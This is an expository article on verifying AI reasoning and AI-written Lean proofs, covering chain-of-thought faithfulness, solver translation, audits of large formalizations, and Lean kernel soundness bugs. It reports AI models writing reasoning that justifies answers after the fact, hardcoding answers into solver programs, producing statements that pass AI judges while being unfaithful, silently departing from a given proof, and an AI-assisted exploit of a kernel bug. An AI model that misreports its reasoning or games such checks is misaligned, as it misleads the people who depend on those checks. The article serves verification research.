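None of these checks shows whether a model reached its answer by the argument it wrote. In a thesis on language model explanations, Lyu calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer. A faithful translation only has to mean the same as the written text. An argument can be valid without being faithful in either sense.

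Suppose Charlie's file also contains a note from a caseworker: "Looks eligible to me." The model answers that Charlie qualifies and cites his birth year, his household and the benefit rule. The argument is valid, and its premises are true. We delete the note, and the model answers that he doesn't qualify. We put the note back and change the birth year to 1999, and the model answers that he qualifies. Evidently the note determined the answer and the birth year had no effect. Z3 could not have detected this, because the note doesn't appear in the argument.

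*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) cites experiments in which Paul and colleagues tampered with models' written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. They concluded that the reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact. About a quarter of the papers surveyed in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) nevertheless treat written reasoning as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* recommends against doing so without further checks.

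Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, combine a logical check with an estimate of what influenced the model. Their system translates the facts in the question and each step of the written reasoning into simple logical statements. It then uses counterfactual tests, which ask how a step would change if the facts were different, to estimate which facts the model relied on. Finally, an SMT solver and a language model together check each step and give it three scores:

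- Groundedness: do all the facts in the question, taken together, support the step?
- Validity: do the facts that the model relied on support the step?
- Utility: does the step help to reach the final answer?

"Validity" here has a narrower sense than usual. In the example of the caseworker's note, the step "Charlie is under 21" would be grounded because his birth year supports it, but it would not be valid in this sense if the model had relied only on the note. On three sets of questions, the system detected unfaithful steps better than three kinds of existing method, including ones that alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. However, the system only estimates what the model relied on, and a language model does part of the checking.

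Another approach is to have the solver compute the answer, as SatLM did. The answer then comes from the formulas, and Lyu argues that Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a system of this design, therefore guarantees a faithful explanation. The guarantee depends on the model leaving the problem to the solver. Amonkar and colleagues found that reasoning models often solved the problem themselves when they were supposed to be translating it, and sometimes wrote the finished answer into the program without any conditions or search. Running such a program outputs the answer without showing how the model reached it.

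The model's actual reasons need not matter for a single decision. If the argument is valid and a person has confirmed the premises, Charlie qualifies regardless of those reasons. But predicting how the model will treat other applicants requires tests in which the facts change, and checking one argument more strictly can't replace those tests.

### Which questions count

The accuracy figures in these studies do not all cover the same questions. When a translation fails to run, a study can count the question as wrong, leave it out or use the model's own answer instead.

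| Study | What the model translates | Questions behind the accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Each step of an argument | All; also passing arguments alone |
| Pei and colleagues | A whole argument or question | All, with failures counted as wrong; also those that ran |
| Wang and colleagues | A contract passage and a claim | All, with failures counted as wrong |
| Amonkar and colleagues | A scheduling problem or puzzle | All, with failures counted as wrong |
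| Kim and colleagues | A logic problem, into Lean | Only those whose Lean code compiled |
| Raza and Milic-Frayling | A logic problem | All, with the model's own answer if no program ran; also those that passed |

Whether accuracy is measured over all questions or only those where the program ran can change which method scores higher. Pei and colleagues report that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FOLIO, FoVer was right on 87.0% of the questions where its program ran, compared with 75.4% for chain of thought on all questions. But the program ran on only 83.3% of the questions, and over all questions FoVer scored 72.4%, slightly below chain of thought. A fair test would score both methods on the questions where the program ran, because the chain of thought score includes questions that were too awkward to translate.

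Reported accuracies for Logic-LM on ProofWriter differ widely. Raza and Milic-Frayling cite its developers' figure of 79.7%, which they obtained by using chain of thought whenever the solver failed. Pei and colleagues counted solver failures as wrong answers and measured 37.0%. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4 and different samples of questions, but much of the gap must come from the scoring, since only about half of the programs ran in Pei and colleagues' test.

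Kim and colleagues exclude code that fails to compile when they calculate accuracy. This makes little difference when GPT-5 translates and proves in one step, because about 98% of its code for FOLIO compiled. It matters more in the two-stage version, where 81.6% compiled and the reported accuracy of 69.9% corresponds to correct answers on about 57% of all the problems.

The more useful figure depends on what happens to the questions the solver can't handle. If a person reviews them, the user needs to know how reliable the solver is on the rest and how many will need review. A 94% success rate on the 45% of arguments that pass could save a lot of work. A company that must answer every customer automatically needs to know the accuracy over all questions, which using a solver has often lowered.

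### Newer models

All these experiments used models that are now old. The most recent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several of the studies rely on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the problems they found are probably much smaller now. In Wang and colleagues' study, the formulas of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, still didn't work in 28.7% of cases after three rounds of repair, while all of Claude's worked. Kim and colleagues note that GPT-4 completed only 10% to 15% of proofs when it had to translate and prove in one step. Results that mostly reflect broken code, such as FoVer's low totals on FOLIO, are therefore weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would perform. Slips such as writing 9:16 for 9:18 have presumably become rarer too, as mistranslations have in mathematics.

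But models have become better at reasoning without a solver. On ProofWriter, the solver improved Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite's score by 35 points because the model did so badly when it reasoned in text alone. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has almost no accuracy to gain. Some of this apparent skill may be memorization, since ProofWriter and FOLIO have been public for years. For strong models, the better reason to use a solver is that it lets someone else check the argument without trusting the model.

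It is harder to predict whether newer models will distort a translation. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in the same year and behaved quite differently under the same instructions, so each new model needs its own test. A low rate of distortion in one set-up may not hold in another, since GPT-5's behaviour changed considerably when Kim and colleagues split the task in two.

Better models will not remove the problem of unstated assumptions, because even a perfect translation can't supply facts missing from the text. The contract in the example doesn't state whether the agreement names the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict from "neutral", and then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The lawyer would answer one or two precise questions instead of checking the whole contract.

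## Audits of formal proofs written by AI

The kernel of a proof assistant checks only a formal proof of a formal statement, but most AI-written Lean proofs come with a paper or textbook in ordinary language. A reader who hears that a result was "checked in Lean" may conclude that the theorem in the paper is true, that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem, or that the proof printed in the paper is correct. These are different claims. If the Lean statement is faithful to the theorem and the kernel has no relevant bug, the theorem is true. The printed proof may still be wrong, because the kernel checked only the Lean version. Finding out which of the claims hold requires reading the files, as a number of mathematicians did in 2026.

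### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024. In November 2026 he set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially an AI-written one, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities applied them to the Riemann proof nine days later, in roughly this form:

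1. Is the Lean statement a correct version of the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean that define "Fermat's Last Theorem" as

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\to\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Fermat's claim was only about positive whole numbers. Lean still compiles the definition because it checks whether the statement is well-formed, not whether it is true.

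A slip like this does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will compile and anyone who tries to write one will eventually find out why. A misstatement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the definition by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than 0, but typed "less than". No natural number is less than 0, so the new statement would be vacuously true, and every kernel would accept a short proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem". Anyone who knows Lean could spot the wrong symbol, but they would have to read the statement to find it.

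The second question is sometimes harder to answer than it sounds. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had compiled it. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code then compiled. It contains 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

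Programs can do most of the work of answering the third and fourth questions, but the answers can go out of date. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. One test checked whether each proof used only the axioms listed on the page. The proofs of eight theorems now used an extra standard axiom, although their files hadn't changed, because the newest version of Lean proved a routine fact differently. Two other files no longer compiled. The theorems still meant the same thing, so this was a bookkeeping problem, but a reader who compared the page with Lean's output would have had reason to worry.

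The same audit found a more serious fault in thirteen statements on the website, which were stronger than what the files prove. Six kernels had accepted all 26 files, but no kernel could have caught these mistakes because they were in the ordinary-language text. The site has since corrected them.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers at once. Buzzard counts 722 papers, around 45% of which came with some Lean code, and 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of those theorems (13%), the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

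In one of the papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks that corollary is an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw the Lean files beside the paper could easily assume that the kernel had accepted a proof of the whole conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code attached to a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same defect.

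OpenAI presented the files as Lean code that goes with the papers and never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. The 38 are therefore gaps rather than deceptions, and they are the easiest kind of gap to find, since a reader only has to compare the main statement in the paper with the main statement in the code.

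Buzzard's 13% covers all 290 theorems, so it is a true rate for this release, but it measures only missing main theorems. It doesn't show how many of the other 252 statements are faithful. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at the release four days after it came out and counted problems instead of papers. They found that 42% of 372 problems had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. A month later Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't asked his questions about many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

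OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code protects against such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three withdrawn papers would still lack code about one time in six ($0.55^3 \approx 0.17$). The evidence is even weaker if all three were withdrawn because of one shared error.

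### Long statements and short ones

A person auditing a machine-checked proof can skip the proof itself but has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because these determine which claim the kernel has verified. The amount of reading varies greatly between theorems.

In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, describes as the longest proof in the history of mathematics. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups.

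The Lean statement is five lines long in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but its file imports over 250,000 more. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of these are crucial because they define the terms in the statement. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in mathlib. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, contained a typical mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the classification as stated would be false and could not be proved. A successful proof therefore rules out most mistakes of this kind.

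An accepted proof can still contain mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. If the definition of some family were too broad, for example, the list would include groups that don't belong there, and the theorem would still be true. The proof would also be easier if the definition of "simple" left out some simple groups. Whoever writes such a proof has to fix the mistakes that block it, but can finish without noticing the ones that help. Those are therefore the mistakes most likely to survive in an accepted proof, and only a reader can find them.

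When a conjecture is open, nobody has a proof that could expose mistakes in its formal statement or the code that statement relies on. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib, according to Buzzard.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, fits on one line of mathlib. Sutherland reproduces it, and in ordinary notation it reads:

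$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \Big(\zeta(s) = 0 \;\land\; \neg\exists n \in \mathbb{N}\; s = -2(n+1) \;\land\; s \ne 1\Big) \;\to\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The Riemann zeta function $\zeta$ equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The formula excludes these listed zeros, written as $-2(n+1)$ because $n$ starts at 0. It also excludes $s = 1$, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so this condition keeps the artificial value at $s = 1$ from affecting the statement.

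A one-line statement still depends on the definition of $\zeta$. Both the statement and the definition come from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They submitted the paper in March 2025, twenty months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped the wording to suit the proof. In the same project they used closely related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, and that work would probably have exposed any serious mistakes in the definitions.

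The two tools that matched Alpöge's theorem to this statement worked from a separate "challenge" file. Members of the Lean community wrote the file, which imports only mathlib and contains the statement with its proof left blank. One of the tools, con-leche, processed 51,692 declarations (definitions and theorems) from the challenge.

Sutherland also compared the compiled mathlib files behind the proof with the official ones and found all 8,322 byte-for-byte identical. This ruled out a doctored copy of the library that defined an easier zeta function under the same name. The theorem relies on Lean's three standard axioms and no others. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported proof.

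To know what Alpöge's 17 million lines prove, a reader therefore has to read only one line, plus definitions that many people have already used. For the classification of finite simple groups, the reader would have to read 5,600 lines.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

If a trusted library already contained all the needed definitions, most statements would be short. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at Meta to build such a library automatically. Thousands of AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, translated 26 open-access textbooks into Lean. The resulting library, ATLAS, has more than 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines. The researchers call it a verified library and conclude that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics is now feasible.

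They knew that compiled code can be unfaithful. The defects they list include a theorem that covers only a special case, and a definition that has the content of a theorem built in, so nothing is left to prove. A program flagged suspicious patterns, and three AI judges then scored each statement for faithfulness, the integrity of its proof and the quality of the code.

A theorem counts as a success if its own proof is complete, even when that proof relies on another theorem from the book whose proof is missing. The success rate can therefore be high even if few theorems are fully verified, with complete proofs for every theorem they rely on directly or indirectly.

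*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes three members of the Lean community who read some of the files and were scathing. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized. He couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent read the algebraic geometry files, where Meta reported about 60%. The system appeared to him to have proved exactly the results already in mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful for algebraic geometry.

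Meta (2026) acknowledges part of this in its June slides on the project. The limitations it lists include that language models still judge faithfulness, that the code is below mathlib's standard, and that people need to curate it. The next steps include working with Lean experts on checks for faithfulness and cheating. The slides don't settle whether McCarthy is right about his book.

If he is right, three AI judges passed more than half the statements in a textbook even though every statement was wrong. That would be a failure of the method rather than bad luck with a few items. AI judges can also reject correct work, as GPT-5.2 did with good translations by newer models in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The critics report on only a few of the library's 26 books, presumably the ones they knew best, so their findings can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole library.

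A random sample could give an estimate of the library's error rate. If experts drew 100 statements at random and found all of them faithful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the library's statements are unfaithful. If they found 40 unfaithful statements, they would know the problem was widespread. Checking the sample would take far less work than reading 26 books and would be more informative than reading only the worst one.

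Errors in a library matter more than errors in a single paper because other people build on the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven members of the Lean community, including Avigad and Buzzard, respond to calls to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. They are optimistic about AI and would welcome a large, coordinated effort, but they warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

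Bastounis and colleagues write that one falsely translated statement in mathlib could invalidate every later result that builds on it. This is too strong for theorems, because Lean ignores a theorem's label and uses only its formal statement. Suppose a theorem labeled "infinitely many primes" really states that there are infinitely many odd numbers. A later proof that cites it obtains only the fact about odd numbers, and will fail to compile if it needed primes. An error in a definition does spread to later results. If a library's definition of "prime" were wrong, every theorem about primes would still have a valid proof but would mean something other than what its readers think.

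### A true theorem and its printed proof

So far the question has been whether a Lean statement matches a theorem. Bastounis and colleagues ask whether a Lean proof matches the proof that someone wrote in ordinary language, and they begin with a small example. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1.$$

The theorem is that $p(x) \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. A bad proof relies on the factorization $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$ and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong because at $x = 0$, $p(x)$ is 1 and the product is $-1$. The claim about the factors is also wrong because $x - 1$ is negative for every $x$ below 1.

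Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the true factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A user who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof would have been misled. In another test, they supplied a correct proof that $\mathrm{tr}(A^2) \ge 0$ for a symmetric matrix $A$, and the model again wrote a different proof. It skipped a change of basis and summed the squares of the matrix's entries directly.

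Neither result is surprising. A model required to produce working Lean code will use the written proof as a guide and revise its code until it compiles. This process doesn't test whether the reasoning stayed the same, and if the written proof is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Such a repair is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

The main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. A Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. In 2026, OpenAI proved that blow-up can occur in the version of the problem with an external force (Villatoro, 2026, *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*). The company published a long paper and a Lean proof.

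One lemma in the paper concerns a periodic function $F$ of two variables. Let $N$ be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let $N^{-1}F$ be the function whose derivative in that direction is $F$ and whose average is zero. The lemma bounds the first $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$ in terms of the derivatives of $F$. The bounds in the paper and in the Lean code are different:

$$\text{paper:}\;\; \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean:}\;\; \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

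The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it includes. The Lean bound requires control over five extra derivatives of $F$, while the paper's bound requires four, so the theorem proved in Lean is weaker than the published one.

The difference arises because the two proofs sum terms that shrink at different rates. Both split $F$ into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k$. Undoing the derivative enlarges wave $k$ by a factor of at most about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives enlarges it by about $|k|^m$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Multiplying these three factors gives about $|k|^{-3}$, and the sum over all pairs $k$ is finite because in two dimensions any power beyond 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses $|k|^{-4}$ instead, so it needs one more derivative.

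By this calculation, the paper's bound is also correct, and the bound in the Lean version is just weaker. The final theorem compiles with the weaker bound, so the formal proof doesn't need the stronger one. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

In their other example, an estimate of how pressure acts across a boundary, the Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's and uses a different method. The paper cites a theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a simpler case of that theorem, which is easier to prove from scratch, but the resulting bound has an extra term.

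Bastounis and colleagues found both mismatches with the help of GPT-6 Astra and then worked through the code by hand. The model took about three minutes for each mismatch. They had told it in advance that they suspected a mistranslation. Two examples found this way show that the Lean code doesn't follow the paper line by line, but they can't be used to estimate what fraction of the paper's lemmas differ from their Lean counterparts. Bastounis and colleagues describe the search for more as unfinished.

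They concede that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct," which is the point that matters most to outsiders. This holds only if the final Lean statement is faithful to the theorem, which they assume in this part of their argument. The concession also fits OpenAI's description of the files as formalizations of the "results presented in" the paper, if "results" means the main theorems. If each numbered lemma also counts as a result, there are two exceptions.

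The printed proof therefore matters to some readers more than others. Readers who only want to know whether these equations allow blow-up have an answer, but anyone who plans to use the lemma with four derivatives has to check the printed argument, because no kernel has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues care about readers who rely on the printed proof because mathematicians value proofs for their ideas as well as their conclusions. They quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, that describes solving problems as only a proxy for understanding. An accepted Lean proof of 13 or 17 million lines will not teach anyone much, so people will learn from the written version and could learn something false from it.

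Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the finished Lean proof back into ordinary language raises the same problem in reverse, because somebody would have to confirm that the new text matches the Lean proof. But the reverse direction has an advantage. It starts from a proof that is known to be correct, so a mistake in the text would be a mistake of exposition and would not cast doubt on the result.

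### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. Their argument relies on a textbook that mentions a number without proof that it exists.

The imaginary author first writes down a procedure that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. The author then picks a particular $e$ and defines $n_e$ as the least natural number $n$ for which the equation

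$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Next comes the fraction $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$, together with the remark that obviously

$$(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1.$$

The algebra is trivial, but the equation may have a solution for every $n$. In that case, $n_e$ and $r_e$ don't exist, and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must translate the remark if $n_e$ exists and refuse if it doesn't. The translator therefore has to determine whether $n_e$ exists.

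No algorithm can do this for every $e$. As with Hilbert's tenth problem, we can turn any program into an equation, with at most nine unknowns, that has a solution for a given $n$ exactly when the program halts on input $n$. For that equation, $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the halting problem. If we had a device that correctly answered every halting question, we could ask it whether the program halts on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, we eventually reach that input and have our answer, but if it halts on all of them, we go on asking forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the device solves the problem. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of $n_e$, they construct versions that even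 stronger devices cannot solve, at every finite level. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't work either, because Lean can accept a wrong translation. The paper demonstrates this with the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$. For every $n$ the equation has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so there is no $n_e$. A translator might nevertheless define $n_e$ with Lean's function `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. This gives $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, so Lean confirms that $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$ and accepts the proof. The accepted translation is about the number 1, even though the number in the original text doesn't exist.

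The theorem is correct, but it is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that handles every $e$, while a real textbook definition involves only one. For $x_1 + x_2 - n$, we needed a single line to see that $n_e$ doesn't exist. Authors who define something as "the least number such that" normally show first that there is one. Systems that guess and check may mistranslate often, but the theorem doesn't show that they are "doomed to mistranslate", as Bastounis and colleagues suggest they are. A human translator would face the same difficulty with the same textbook, and no method would settle every case for humans either.

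A translator can also avoid the decision altogether by making existence an explicit hypothesis:

> If $n$ is the least natural number for which the equation has no solution, and $r = 1/(n+1)$, then $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

A simple program could write this sentence for every $e$, and it would always be true. If no such $n$ exists, the statement is vacuously true, but the doubtful assumption is now explicit. No conclusion about $r$ follows in later theorems until somebody proves that $n$ exists.

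The conditional version may not be faithful, because the author wrote as if $n_e$ existed and the conditional leaves that open. A stricter translator could write instead that such an $n$ exists and that the identity holds for it. The same program could also produce this version for every $e$. For $x_1 + x_2 - n$ it would be false, so Lean would correctly never accept a proof of the textbook's claim. In both cases, the translator only has to write down what the sentence means. The difficulty that Bastounis and colleagues identify arises when they also require the translator to find out whether the author's assumption is true.

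They could answer that mathematicians expect this, since a library of conditional theorems is of little use if the conditions are unproved. Someone has to prove the conditions, but that is ordinary mathematical work, done one condition at a time, and the book usually contains the argument. A translator also doesn't have to settle every case. It can output "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to do so.

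Default values are a practical hazard. In Lean, dividing a number by 0 gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives 0. These conventions save users from proving at every step that an expression makes sense, and experienced users know to guard against them, as Loeffler and Stoll do with the condition $s \ne 1$. Someone reading an AI-written definition can search for `sInf`, division and subtraction of natural numbers, and check whether each one could ever return its default value.

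## Errors found in the checkers

The audits of AI-written proofs relied on Lean's kernel to accept only proofs that obey Lean's rules. In July 2026 the kernel accepted a proof that broke them, and people using AI models soon found more mistakes in the kernel's code. SMT solvers have a much longer record of wrong answers.

### What a passing check relies on

A kernel is a program, so trusting its results means trusting its code and whatever it runs on. The code has to follow the rules of the logic, and a compiler has to translate it correctly into machine instructions. The kernel also relies on a runtime, which is supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic on very large numbers. The hardware has to work correctly too. The Rowhammer attack, for example, changes bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. Even a perfect kernel on a perfect machine would accept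 proofs of false statements if the axioms and rules contradicted one another.

A solver's user has to trust far more code than a proof assistant's user. A proof assistant's kernel typically has several thousand lines, while Z3 has hundreds of thousands. Z3's code simplifies formulas, splits cases and handles each kind of arithmetic, and a mistake almost anywhere in it could produce a wrong "unsat" because no small final component rechecks the answer.

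### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug looked minor because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

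*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes another bug, which let Lean's kernel accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar produced the "disproof" with AI assistance and published it on July 25. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

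The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another structure, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel converts nested types into a simpler form, and in one unusual case the conversion dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. A malformed expression in that part could then produce a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

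Ordinary Lean users would not have run into this error, because Lean's front end, which translates what they type into the kernel's language, does check the part that the kernel missed. Some people suggested blocking ways to bypass the front end. De Moura rejected this because the kernel exists so that nobody has to trust the rest of Lean, and an attacker could get around the front end anyway.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, the independent kernel, but only in a version that was a week old. Nanoda did check the part that Lean missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the malformed expression there. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently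 become good enough to find the Lean bug.

Two other safeguards failed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, did not provide protection on its own. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. They were proving lean4lean correct, but the proof didn't yet cover inductive types.

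### The bug hunt that followed

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes and fixed them in six sets of changes. As with the Collatz bug, a user could trigger them only by bypassing the front end. Nanoda caught all of them. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem about the wider bug hunt.

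*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a different kind of fault, which came to light in September. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result. For one text-handling function, the compiled code returned a different result from the function's definition on an extreme input. The two results contradicted each other, and the company used the contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was working as designed, and Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler.

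The fault affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. That proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it cannot have used this shortcut.

Bugs in the runtime can also affect programs that have been proved correct. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The tests found faults only in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of these faults was in Lean's runtime.

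### Several kernels, some of them verified

Lean's developers responded in October with a command that exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel, in a sandbox that limits what the proof's code can do. In its strictest mode, the command also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura says it runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop if memory becomes corrupted, rather than silently produce a wrong answer.

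Con-leche is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. His first idea, at the end of July, was a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because its proof covers the checking algorithm once and for all.

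The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each object in the accepted proofs so that all the proved statements are true. Since a contradiction can't be true of any sets, con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof and also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

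The guarantee holds if the set theory is consistent, the official kernel checked the proof correctly, and the compiler and runtime faithfully run the algorithm. Con-ron addresses the third condition. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. Con-leche and Con-ron are both among the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

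Rechecking may become difficult as proofs grow. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that exporting a whole development and checking it from the start won't scale to the billion-line libraries some people now propose.

### Why one assumption always remains

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem explains why nobody could have removed the first condition. A consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

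The argument builds on the proof of the first theorem. For a system $S$, let $G$ be Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "$S$ can't prove $G$", and let $\mathrm{Con}(S)$ be the sentence "$S$ never proves a contradiction". If $S$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$. Otherwise $S$ could verify its own proof of $G$ and conclude that $G$ is provable, which contradicts $G$. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside $S$, so $S$ proves

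$$\mathrm{Con}(S) \to G.$$

If $S$ also proved $\mathrm{Con}(S)$, modus ponens would yield $G$, which a consistent $S$ can't prove.

Con-leche accepts proofs that use essentially all of Lean's theory, so an unconditional proof in Lean that Con-leche never accepts a contradiction would amount to Lean proving its own consistency. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. We can prove Lean's consistency in a stronger system, but then we have to assume that the stronger system is consistent.

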